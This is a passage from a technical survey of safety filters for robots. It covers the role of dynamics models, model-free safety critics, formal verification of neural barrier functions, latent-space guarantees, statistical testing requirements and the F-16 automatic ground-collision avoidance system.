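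If the whole floor is damp, the cart could instead brake for one cycle while it is still several metres from the wall. This test would reveal the weaker braking while the cart still had room to stop. It would not help with the oil, because the cart would be braking on the dry part of the floor.

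## Is the dynamics model the bottleneck?

On the damp floor, the cart crashed because its forward model was wrong, although its classifier judged every predicted state correctly. Cases like this suggest that the model is the bottleneck, meaning that a more accurate model would improve the filter more than a better version of any other part. The argument has four premises:

1. A state classifier judges states, so it can judge an action only through a prediction of the state that the action leads to.
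2. If the prediction is wrong, an unsafe action can pass even when the classifier is perfect.
3. Accurate predictions over the horizon that a filter needs are hard to obtain, above all when the robot touches things, works near people or meets unfamiliar conditions.
4. Safety margins wide enough to cover the prediction errors cost the robot too much freedom.

The conclusion is that the model limits what the filter can do.

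### What the premises establish

The first premise follows from logic alone, because braking and accelerating start from the same state and a function of that state alone gives both the same result. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about control barrier functions, which need the dynamics or an estimate of them whenever the robot checks an action. But this doesn't mean that every filter has to use a state classifier.

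The second premise is also a logical claim, and the damp floor example is enough to prove it. The example shows that unsafe actions can pass, but not how often they do. Many wrong predictions don't change the classifier's verdict, such as the one that was 5 cm too optimistic when the cart had 10 cm to spare.

The third premise is empirical. There is good evidence for it in contact, where tiny differences in position can decide whether a cup falls, and in unfamiliar conditions, where world models hallucinate. People are hard to predict partly because their actions depend on decisions that no sensor can measure, so even an exact model of a pedestrian's body would leave several next steps possible.

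The fourth premise is also empirical, but it includes a judgement about how much freedom is too much, which differs between a delivery cart and a surgical robot.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the dynamics model is one limit. Showing that it is the bottleneck requires replacing it with a perfect model and counting the failures that remain. Bolla's exact simulator comes close to this test, and more than a third of episodes still contained a violation in one combination of policy and benchmark.

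### Filters that judge the action directly

A filter can avoid relying on the first premise by scoring the state and the action together, as a safety critic does. Researchers call such filters model-free.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained a critic by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action. In every step, the robot earns between 0 and 1, depending on how far it is from the failure set, and it pays a penalty for entering that set. Training multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so a fixed penalty would almost vanish if the failure were far ahead. Sue and colleagues therefore use a penalty that grows with the time step t:

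1 / (γ^t (1 − γ))

After discounting, this penalty is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the reward the robot could have collected before failing. A perfectly learned score is therefore positive if the robot can still stay safe after the action and negative if it can't. When the proposed action scores too low, the filter replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

The guarantee holds only if the critic's scores are perfect. When they aren't, engineers raise the threshold above zero until the filter works. In a simulated driving task whose shortest route crossed a forbidden zone, the unfiltered policy stayed safe in fewer than 2% of episodes. With the filter's threshold set to about 67, it stayed safe in every episode. The same critic also protected four controllers that had not trained alongside it. Three stayed safe in every episode, and the fourth did so in 98.8%.

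He and colleagues define what a score of this kind must satisfy. A state-action control barrier function comes with a set S of states. With the signs chosen so that zero or more means safe, it has to meet three conditions:

- S contains at least one state and no failure states.
- From every state in S, at least one action scores zero or more.
- Every action that scores zero or more from a state in S leads to another state in S.

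A robot that starts in S and takes only such actions never fails. The training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state x, an action u and the next state x′. In one version, reinforcement learning fits the function to

Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The first version uses the recorded next state in the safety recursion instead of the model's prediction. A second version learns from runs of an expert controller that keeps the robot safe when it starts in at least some states.

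He and colleagues compared the reinforcement-learning version with a model-based filter, for which they trained one network to predict a simulated vehicle's motion and another to judge the predicted states. The vehicle drove among four obstacles from 141 starting states that both filters classified as safe. The table gives the share of runs without a violation:

| Task controller | No filter | Model-based filter | State-action filter |
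|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards the goal only | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Also steers away from obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Learned, without safety training | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Learned, with a penalty for violations | 82% | 89% | 100% |

He and colleagues say the model-based filter probably did worse because the errors of its two networks combined. They did not test this by giving that filter the true equations of motion, so its judging network may be the main reason it did worse.

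Their guarantee covers the expert version, not the one that produced these results. If the learned functions violate their training conditions by at most ε, the vehicle stays safe provided that training added an extra margin of

2ε / (1 − β)

where β is the share of its safety margin that the vehicle must keep from one step to the next under the expert. With the paper's values, ε = 0.083 and β = 0.1, the extra margin is 0.18. With the same error and β = 0.9, it would be 1.66. He and colleagues warn that the permitted region can shrink to nothing when β is close to 1. A filter without a forward model therefore still pays for its errors in freedom, as the fourth premise claims for filters that have one.

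Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, learn the boundary between safe and unsafe commands. For the cart at 1.3 m and 2 m/s, this boundary is a single number, an acceleration of about 0.93 m/s². For a car with two controls, steering and acceleration, it is a straight line through the possible combinations. In general, a network takes the state x and returns a and b, and the filter picks the command u closest to the proposed one that satisfies

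a(x) · u ≥ b(x)

One training method starts from an existing safe set. It samples states in the set, holds each of several hundred random commands for a short time, and labels a command safe if the robot is still in the set afterwards. The other method needs no such set and uses reinforcement learning to reward boundaries that keep the robot within its limits.

All the tests were simulations. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to stay near the centre of its track. The filter trained on labels allowed no violations in three tasks, without retraining, and the one trained by reinforcement learning allowed a few. For a running robot with 16 state variables, a safe set was too hard to design, so only the filter trained by reinforcement learning was practical. Its violations were about as rare as those of a standard safe-learning method, but the task policy took the robot into states unlike those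 in the filter's training. The paper proves that the filter keeps the system safe if its boundary admits only safe commands at the edge of the safe set, but it doesn't prove that a trained network produces such a boundary.

More recent work has the same gap. *FAITH* (2026) describes its critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does provide a certificate, but leaves tests on real robots and the extension to uncertain systems for future work.

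### The dynamics are in the data

These filters have no explicit dynamics model, but they still learn the dynamics. Suppose a critic learned from recordings of the cart on a dry floor. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, it gives holding speed a score of 0.10. On the damp floor the cart needs 1.45 m to stop, so the correct score is −0.15. The critic still gives 0.10 and approves the action that leads to the crash, as the explicit filter did.

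*From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) describes a safety filter that uses a recording instead of an explicit model. The filter handles linear systems, whose response scales in proportion to the command. If one long recording contains enough variety and no noise, every motion of a given length is a weighted sum of stretches from it. For example, if full braking took 0.2 m/s off the cart's speed in one stretch, half of that stretch predicts that half braking will take off 0.1 m/s. The filter searches these sums for a safe plan without estimating an equation. Bajelani and van Heusden call the recording an implicit model. On the damp floor, full braking takes off only 0.16 m/s per cycle, so every plan that relies on the recorded braking is wrong.

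Some filters that researchers call model-free use an explicit model. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2021) use "model-free" to mean only that nobody has to write down the dynamics equations. Their filter simulates each command it considers, and simulation takes 98% of its computing time. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a simplified model of a humanoid's movement to filter actions during training, and the robot then runs without a filter.

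Sue and colleagues also needed a model for their one physical test. The robot was a soft silicone limb, bent by four heated metal coils, that must not bend more than 30 degrees. Training on the limb itself would have been slow, so they recorded random movements, trained a simulator on them and trained the critic in the simulator. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted range. The filter kept the limb within the limit during one programmed sequence of movements, but only with a threshold of 90 instead of 0, which made the filter very conservative. The test supports the claim that model errors restrict what the robot is allowed to do. It also shows that a filter can keep a robot safe with a poor model if the task doesn't need the movements the filter rules out.

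Filters without a forward model have an advantage because the critic has to learn only which actions are safe, not everything that will happen next, and errors from a separate prediction can't add to its own. But the successes above come from cars, carts and a single limb moving through free space. In cluttered manipulation, Bolla's critics were barely better than chance at telling a safe action from an unsafe one in the same situation.

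The first premise therefore doesn't hold for every filter, but every filter still needs some part, whether a model, a critic or a recording, that captures how actions change the state. If the dynamics change, that part is out of date, and only its safety margin still protects the robot.

### Where a crude model is enough

A filter can often use a worst-case bound instead of accurate predictions, if the robot has plenty of space and is safe once it stops. The third and fourth premises assume that the filter needs accurate predictions.

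Suppose the cart can brake at 2 m/s², but its filter allows for an oil spill and assumes only 1 m/s². At a top speed of 2 m/s, the cart has to start slowing down 2 m before the wall instead of 1 m, which adds half a second. That lengthens an 11 s, 20 m trip by about 5%. If the cart shuttles between machines 1 m apart, each trip takes 1.73 s instead of 1.41 s, a delay of 22%. In both cases the filter needs only one fact about the dynamics, the braking rate, and it still works when it assumes half the true value. Safety systems that stop a factory robot when a person approaches rely on similar calculations.

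Lavanakul and colleagues built the safe set for one of their simulated cars from its maximum braking alone. A car heading straight for the obstacle must keep at least its stopping distance, and one driving directly away needs no gap. Zhao and colleagues derive their safe set from limits on speed and acceleration. In the simplest version of their rule, the distance to an obstacle must be at least the closing speed multiplied by the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. The cart needs 1 s to stop from its top speed of 2 m/s, so it must keep 2 m away at that speed, twice its stopping distance, and 1 m away at 1 m/s, four times its stopping distance. In simulation, their filter allowed no violations, even for a four-legged robot with 12 controls. However, the rule assumes that only one obstacle at a time is close enough to matter, and the filter still used the exact simulator to choose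 each command.

Crude bounds stop working when the robot has to operate close to failure. A hand reaching between two cups can't keep twice the necessary distance from both. A bound on speed doesn't help much with the open bag of sweets either, because whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag deforms. A filter that allowed for every way the bag might deform would probably never let the arm lift it.

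### Limits that a perfect model leaves in place

A perfect forward model still needs the present state as input. An opaque bottle full of rice looks the same as an empty one, so no model can predict from a colour image whether tilting the bottle will cause a spill. When Kim and colleagues added a touch sensor, their world model predicted spills much more reliably. But a better model can sometimes make up for a missing sensor, as the model trained to reconstruct infrared images did in the wax experiment.

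The latent can also lose something that the sensors recorded. Mootz and colleagues prove that if two scenes have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the action must treat them the same way. The proof covers filters that predict the next latent and score it, so even perfect latent predictions would not help. In their maze, a second encoder made up for the block missing from the planner's latent, with no change to the dynamics model.

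People also have to decide what counts as a failure. Most latent filters fix this during training, but *AnySafe* lets a user specify the failure at runtime with an image of the situation to avoid, without changing the world model. Every filter, with or without a model, depends on people to define failure, but this matters little where they already agree, as they do about hitting a wall.

Finally, a filter can be no better than its fallback. He and colleagues trained one version of their filter on an expert controller and another by reinforcement learning. From one of the starting positions they plotted, the first version failed. The expert got stuck inside an obstacle from there, so the filter had learned no safe way out. The second version steered the same vehicle around the obstacle. This is a single starting position in a simulation, but the vehicle's dynamics were identical in both cases,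 so a better dynamics model would not have prevented the first version's failure. Bolla's results suggest the same, since two simple lifting motions accounted for most of his filter's benefit.

### When the model is the binding limit

A narrower version of the original claim holds. Any filter, whatever its form, has to represent how actions change the state accurately enough for the margin of error the task allows. The dynamics model is the bottleneck when its errors require a larger margin than that, provided that the sensors and latent representation capture what matters, people agree on what counts as failure, and a working fallback exists.

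Manipulating fragile objects, running on legs and driving near the limit of a tyre's grip often meet these conditions. The stiffer M&M's bags may be the clearest case. The bags were visible to the camera, the definition of a spill had not changed, and the fallback had worked on other bags, so Nakamura and colleagues suspected the world model's predictions. In a dense crowd, the bottleneck is the robot's model of how people move, because worst-case bounds on their movement leave the robot no path.

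A slow robot in an open building needs only a rough figure for its braking, and its safety depends more on whether it detects an obstacle in time. The limit for the wax was information about its temperature, and for the ball in the maze it was the latent. For a household robot that tidies shelves, the limit may be the definition of failure, since owners will disagree about how roughly it may push their belongings. For a drone, the limit may be the fallback, because it can't simply stop its motors.

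In simulation, engineers can look for the part that most limits the filter by replacing one part at a time with an exact version and counting the remaining failures and refusals. The limiting part can change as they improve the filter. Once Bolla's filter had exact dynamics, errors of a few millimetres in the objects' positions could remove much of its benefit.

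## What verification has to show, and which methods can show it

A manufacturer that says its filter keeps a robot safe is making six claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The failure set covers the harms that matter.
2. The classifier accepts no unsafe state in the operating domain.
3. The forward model's error stays within its stated bound.
4. The fallback works from every state that the filter accepts.
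5. The computation finishes within the control cycle.
6. The other five claims remain true once the filter changes which states the robot visits.

The last claim is easy to overlook. An engineer might measure the cart's braking in a few test stops and then install a filter that brakes hundreds of times an hour. If the brakes overheat and weaken, the measurements will no longer be accurate, even though every part passed its own test.

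According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee only states conditions under which a robot will not suffer a specified kind of failure. They say that critics who object that guarantees promise absolute safety, which no machine can offer, are misinterpreting them. In their view, the assumed set of disturbances D is one of those conditions, so it belongs to the operating domain just as the weather does.

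### Proving that a barrier function is valid

A test checks a network's output for some inputs. Formal verification proves a statement about its output for every input in a region. Researchers have applied it to control barrier functions that are neural networks. Such a network, B, gives each state a score, and the filter keeps that score at zero or above. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider robots whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. They verify two conditions:

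- B(x) is negative for every failure state x.
- For every other state x with B(x) ≥ 0, some action u satisfies ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αB(x).

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which B changes as the robot moves, and α is a positive constant. B may fall while it is large, but when it reaches zero the robot must have an action that keeps B from falling further. The states with B ≥ 0 therefore form a safe set, meaning a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states.

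For the cart, at distance d from the wall and moving at speed v, B = d − v²/4 meets both conditions. B is negative whenever d is, and full braking reduces d and the stopping distance v²/4 by the same amount, so B stays constant.

Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a trained network with thousands of weights. One automatic method uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the barrier function is valid. These solvers are slow on large networks because they work with the exact nonlinear formulas.

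Bound propagation replaces the exact formulas with simpler ones that are certain to lie above or below them:

1. Take a small region of states.
2. Replace each neuron's response curve with two straight lines, one that stays above the curve throughout the region and one that stays below it.
3. Combine these lines layer by layer into linear bounds on B and on its slope.
4. Bound the dynamics f and g in the same way, and combine everything into a bound on the barrier condition.
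5. Evaluate the bound at the region's corners, where a linear function takes its largest and smallest values.

If the pessimistic bound meets the condition, the computer has proved that the condition holds throughout the region. If even the optimistic bound violates the condition, the barrier function is invalid. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the computer splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

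Splitting a neuron's input range can tighten the bounds on its output. A common type of neuron outputs max{0, y} for an input y. If y can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the lower line is 0 and the upper line is 0.75(y + 1). At y = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the upper line gives 0.75. If the computer splits the range at y = 0, the function is linear on each side, so the bounds are exact.

The fourth step must handle products, because the condition multiplies the slope of B by the robot's motion and both vary within the region. For example, if p is at least 1 and q is at least 3, then (p − 1)(q − 3) cannot be negative, so pq ≥ 3p + q − 3, a lower bound that is linear in p and q. Earlier methods that split regions in this way worked only for networks that used the type of neuron in the example above. Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to smoother neurons.

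They verified six networks, each for a different system, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. They also ran dReal, an SMT solver, on four of them:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
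| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times as fast as dReal wherever both finished. Networks of the same size took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes to verify, so verification time depends at least as much on the system being controlled as on the number of neurons.

The systems were small. One, a pole balanced on a cart, has four state variables. As with a grid, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The method splits only the regions that need it, mostly those where B or the barrier condition is close to zero, but this probably can't offset that growth. By comparison, Nakamura and colleagues' latent for the bag of sweets has 98,304 numbers.

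The same approach could verify a learned safety value V. The verifier would only have to prove that the states with V ≥ 0 form a safe set, even if V doesn't solve its recursion exactly. For an image-based filter, the proof would have to cover the value network, the classifier and the world model together. Nakamura and colleagues instead tested their learned value against a grid for the three-variable car and by experiment for the bag.

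### A proof about a model

These proofs are about the equations f and g, not the robot itself. In the pole-balancing benchmark, the equations leave out friction between the cart and its track, and the proof covers only states where the pole is within 30 degrees of upright. If a neural network models the dynamics, bound propagation can handle that network too, but the proof is then about the network's predictions.

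The proof for B = d − v²/4 is correct, but a cart that relies on it crashes on the damp floor, where the cart brakes at only 1.6 m/s². An engineer can instead prove the condition for every braking strength of at least 1.6 m/s², using B = d − v²/3.2. Someone then has to show that the real braking never falls below 1.6 m/s², which only measurements can support.

Measurements can't fully establish that the set D is wide enough. Hsu and colleagues point out that some model and some choice of D can always reproduce any recorded history, if only by allowing the next state to be anything. An engineer can therefore always widen D to cover the existing data, but the next hour may still fall outside it. Widening D until it allows everything would leave no safe actions.

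An engineer can also check a simple fallback against a model. For the balanced pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues designed the feedback controller from a linear approximation of the equations. They then used numerical optimisation to check that it keeps the pendulum inside their elliptical safe set under the full nonlinear equations.

### From the latent to the robot

In a filter that works from images, the barrier function scores latents, so a proof about that function is a proof about latents. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a proof also holds for the real system.

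Let γ be the largest difference, over all states in the domain, between the predicted and the actual rate of change of the latent. Let L be the steepest slope of B. An error of γ can then change the rate of B by at most Lγ. If the controller enforces the barrier condition in the latent model, the real system satisfies

rate of change of B ≥ −αB − Lγ

When B falls to −Lγ/α, the right side is zero, so B can't fall further. B may therefore end up slightly below zero, and the designer must make sure that every latent with B ≥ −Lγ/α is still safe.

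In the two-car example, a robot car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another car that drives at a constant speed of 1. The full state has six variables (a position and a heading for each car), while the latent has three (the cars' relative position and the robot car's heading). A disturbance that the model leaves out can change the robot car's motion by up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier function must use a target distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the robot car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5. A larger α would make the margin smaller, but the proof would then require faster wheels.

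Lutkus and colleagues knew γ because they designed this latent by hand and chose the limit on the disturbance. For a learned latent, γ is the worst error over the whole domain, which samples can only estimate. They estimated it for a network that compressed the four variables of a cart and pole into two, and they say this was not a rigorous verification. That test was about stability, so it used a function that measures how far the system is from balance. The theorem applied up to a value of 6.71 and guaranteed only that the value would settle below 3.13. Simulated runs settled much closer to balance.

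### Safety information that the latent lacks

The theorem also requires that no unsafe state has the same latent as a state it certifies. With a lossy encoder, every latent may fail this condition. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. A latent model can be exact because, without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two quantities and the force on the cart, not on the cart's position.

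In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents, actions and prediction errors were identical in both runs, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 s and the other after 1.8 s. No monitor that receives only latents and actions can distinguish the two runs.

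A missing quantity does less damage if it decays on its own. In a second example, a hidden quantity grows in proportion to a visible one and decays at a rate a, much as a motor heats up under load and cools in air. The latent barrier function gives a margin of 0.5 throughout. If a is 0.8, the hidden quantity can reduce this by up to 0.4, leaving a true margin of at least 0.1. If a is 0.5, it can eliminate the margin entirely. As a approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit.

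Mootz and colleagues call this possible loss the fibre defect. It is the largest amount by which the true safety margin can fall below that of a reference state among the reachable states that share a latent. If D̄ is its worst value over all latents, and B never exceeds the true margin at the reference states, then

true safety margin ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The designer therefore has to raise the barrier by both margins and recheck the barrier condition at the new boundary. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, D̄ is finite exactly when safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. An engineer can check this before training a controller.

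To see how the two margins behave for learned encoders, the team trained 30 pairs of small networks to compress the four variables of the cart and pole into two numbers. They also trained one network in each pair to keep the cart's position recoverable from those two numbers. On a scale where the true margin is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, the median estimate of D̄ was 0.03 for the networks trained to keep the position and 0.80 for the others. With α = 4, the estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 networks trained to keep the position, but for none of the 29 other networks that the team could evaluate. With α = 1, they left one for only 3 of the 30 networks trained to keep the position.

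This difference was not apparent from the latent model's error, which was larger on average for the networks that kept the position. All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the comparison measures what an engineer could hope to certify, not how well the cart behaved. The networks received the physical state instead of images. The team estimated both margins from samples, so even the successful cases are not certified.

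### A probability instead of a worst case

Lutkus and colleagues suggested estimating the dynamics error by conformal prediction, the method behind conformal calibration. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compute bounds on the error of an image-based world model that hold with a chosen probability. A network estimates how the size and direction of the error depend on the latent and the action, and calibration on held-out transitions sets the scale of the bounds. The planner uses these bounds to compute a tube of latents that the robot could reach. It keeps the tube out of states that a calibrated classifier marks as violations, and inside a region that contains most of the calibration latents.

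One way to limit the probability of failure over a plan of T steps to δ is to calibrate each step at δ/T. With δ = 5% and T = 20, each step may exceed its bound 0.25% of the time, and calibration needs at least 399 transitions to give any finite bound. An hour at ten cycles per second has 36,000 steps, so the same method would need at least 719,999 transitions.

Nath and colleagues report that their method is safer and reaches more goals than rival methods. Their guarantee assumes that errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which they collected from runs with random starting states and goals. Keeping the tube near the calibration latents makes this assumption more plausible. But this restricts only the latents, so a planner could still choose an unusual action at a latent close to the calibration data.

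### How many tests it takes

Where nobody can prove a claim, the evidence has to come from counting failures. If a filter accepts unsafe actions at a rate p, the probability that it accepts none in n independent unsafe cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an engineer needs enough cases without a failure to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

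| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed if no failure occurs |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate below 1 in 100 | 299 unsafe cases |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 unsafe cases |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 unsafe cases |
| Less than one failure per 1,000 hours | about 3,000 hours |
| Less than one failure per million hours | about 3 million hours |

One robot running continuously would need 342 years to log three million hours, and 1,000 robots would need about 125 days. If the test plan allows one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. If engineers retrain the classifier, they have to restart the count because it is now a different filter.

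Published experiments are much smaller. In all 20 of Kim and colleagues' trials, the filter with both cameras lifted the pan of wax in time, but this supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 14%.

The 2,995 cases must also be unsafe and independent. Thousands of frames from one spill count as roughly one case. In the maze, where nearly every episode contained one independent hazard, Mootz and colleagues would need about 3,000 episodes, as many as they recorded for the whole study. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues would need about 20 times the 150 deliberate spills they recorded.

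A test of 2,995 cases can also miss a rare blind spot. If one unsafe case in 10,000 involves a glass door that the filter never detects, the test has a 74% chance of including no glass door. An engineer who wants the same assurance for glass doors needs 2,995 cases that involve them.

### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply these numbers without anyone getting hurt. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed cover 3 million hours in under two weeks.

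However, more simulated hours reduce only the uncertainty about the failure rate inside the simulator. If the real robot's outcome differs from the simulated one in up to 1% of cases, a simulated failure rate below 0.1% shows only that the real rate is below 1.1%. To show with 95% confidence that outcomes differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, an engineer would need to run 2,995 cases both in simulation and on the real robot without a disagreement, which is as many real cases as it takes to test the filter directly.

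The test is even weaker if the filter uses the simulator itself as its forward model, as in Bolla's experiments. The filter's predictions then match the test exactly, so no number of runs can expose an error in the simulator's physics. Simulation is better for finding failures than for ruling them out, because engineers can search it for the worst combinations of load, friction and position and then repeat those on the real robot.

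### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A robot can check some of a proof's assumptions as it works. After each cycle, it can compare the measured state with the set of states the model allowed. If the sensors are right, a single state outside that set disproves the bound on the model's error. A state inside the set is weaker evidence, because it tests the model only for what the robot was doing at the time. For example, driving at constant speed doesn't test the model's assumptions about braking.

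The alarm has to go off while the fallback still works, because the proof for the fallback usually depends on the same assumption. Suppose the cart's proof requires braking of at least 1.6 m/s², and each measurement can be off by up to 0.2 m/s². If the alarm sounds at any reading below 1.8 m/s², it will catch any braking that is too weak, but it will sometimes stop a cart whose brakes are good enough, because braking of 1.9 m/s² can give a reading of 1.7 m/s².

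Other checks are simpler. A scale can confirm that the load is within its limit, and a thermometer can confirm that the brake temperature is. A separate timer can trigger the fallback if the filter hasn't returned a result by the end of the cycle. Checking for information missing from the latent requires a signal that bypasses the encoder. In the cart-and-pole example, a position sensor on the track would be enough.

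### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Strongest evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The failure set covers the harms that matter | Reviews by people who know the task, and accident records | A way to show that the list is complete |
| The classifier accepts no unsafe state | Proofs for small systems with known equations (Vertovec and colleagues), and calibrated error rates for image-based filters | Proofs for image-based filters, and error rates for each rare hazard |
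| The model's error stays within its bound | Direct measurements of quantities such as braking, and calibrated bounds on latent errors (Nath and colleagues) | Bounds for conditions absent from the data |
| The fallback works from every accepted state | Checks against the equations of simple machines (Wabersich and colleagues), and simulated trials | Enough physical trials from states where the fallback only just works |
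| The computation finishes in time | Long timing runs on the robot's own computer, with a timer that triggers the fallback | Guaranteed maximum times for optimisers and large networks |
| The claims remain true together | Proofs that cover every accepted state and every disturbance in D | Statistical guarantees, tested on robots, for data that the filter itself changes |

No calculation can prove the first claim, and even careful teams can get the definition of failure wrong. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues trained all their classifiers on labels that counted contact as a failure during braking but not during the five pushes before it. They evaluated the filters on corrected labels. Calibrating on the original labels would have bounded the wrong error rate without revealing the mistake.

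They also checked the fallback in the maze. In all 2,500 simulated rollouts they examined, the ball was at rest after ten braking actions and touched nothing afterwards. If those rollouts were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.12% for states like the ones tested. A filter that often intervenes at the last moment may use the fallback from harder states than those tested.

Timing is the easiest claim to test, since a robot running at ten cycles per second produces 36,000 examples an hour. The test needs that many because even a late rate of 1 in 1,000 means 36 late cycles an hour. The average time is little help, because an optimiser may need far more steps in a tight corner than in open space, so the slow cycles can also be the dangerous ones.

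When the filter changes where the robot goes, a proof that covers every accepted state still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often the robot visits each one. An error rate does depend on that, so engineers have to measure it again with the filter running. They can add rates measured this way to get an upper limit on how often any component fails. For example, if the classifier is wrong in at most 0.1% of cycles and the model's error exceeds its bound in at most 0.2%, at least one of the two fails in at most 0.3% of cycles, even if the failures are not independent.

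## Filters in service, and what standards and law require

Some safety filters have protected people for years. They are far simpler than a filter built on a world model, which is a large part of why engineers could verify them.

### A simple checker around a complex controller

Aerospace engineers call the approach run time assurance. Because they can't fully verify the main controller, they add a small checker that they can fully verify. An early form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to let engineers try new control software on running machines.

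Hobbs and colleagues describe a Simplex system as a complex controller surrounded by a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In one version, engineers verify these three simpler parts before the machine runs. In another, as in model predictive shielding, the computer simulates the backup controller in every cycle, and engineers don't verify it in advance.

The approach is attractive in aviation because the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure occurs about once in a billion flight hours. Showing a rate that low by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

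Hobbs and colleagues also advise leaving the filter out when a simple controller can do the job or engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller, because the filter would then only add cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers.

A safety filter must itself be checked, but a second checker would need a third, and so on. Supporters of Simplex answer that simple switching logic and preplanned backup actions leave little to check. Engineers can also verify each part separately by stating what it assumes about its inputs and proving what it guarantees about its outputs. The cart's distance sensor might guarantee an error below 5 cm, and the stopping test might assume the same bound. If each guarantee covers the next part's assumption, the proofs combine into one for the whole system.

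### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a filter of this kind for a fighter jet, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a US Air Force article by Thuloweit, explains that the computer continuously compares the jet's predicted flight path with a terrain profile it generates from onboard elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

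The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during the recovery and adds a buffer to the terrain. The filter therefore simulates its fallback, just as the cart's filter simulates braking. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance. It matches what pilots learn in training, and Hobbs and colleagues say this helped pilots to trust it. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

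On 5 May 2016, a student pilot over the southwestern United States passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student told Thuloweit that he woke up, was confused for a second, saw the ground coming and began to pull up, but the system had already started the recovery.

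### When to intervene

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere with the pilot, and the third was to prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

The engineers therefore had to define "needless". They measured the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than that remains, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. At its average descent rate of more than 900 feet per second, the student's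 aircraft would lose over 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which protects them less.

The "do no harm" requirements limit when the system may activate. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

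### The record since 2014

The test squadron's commander said the system had saved four pilots by late August 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the counts may come from different times.

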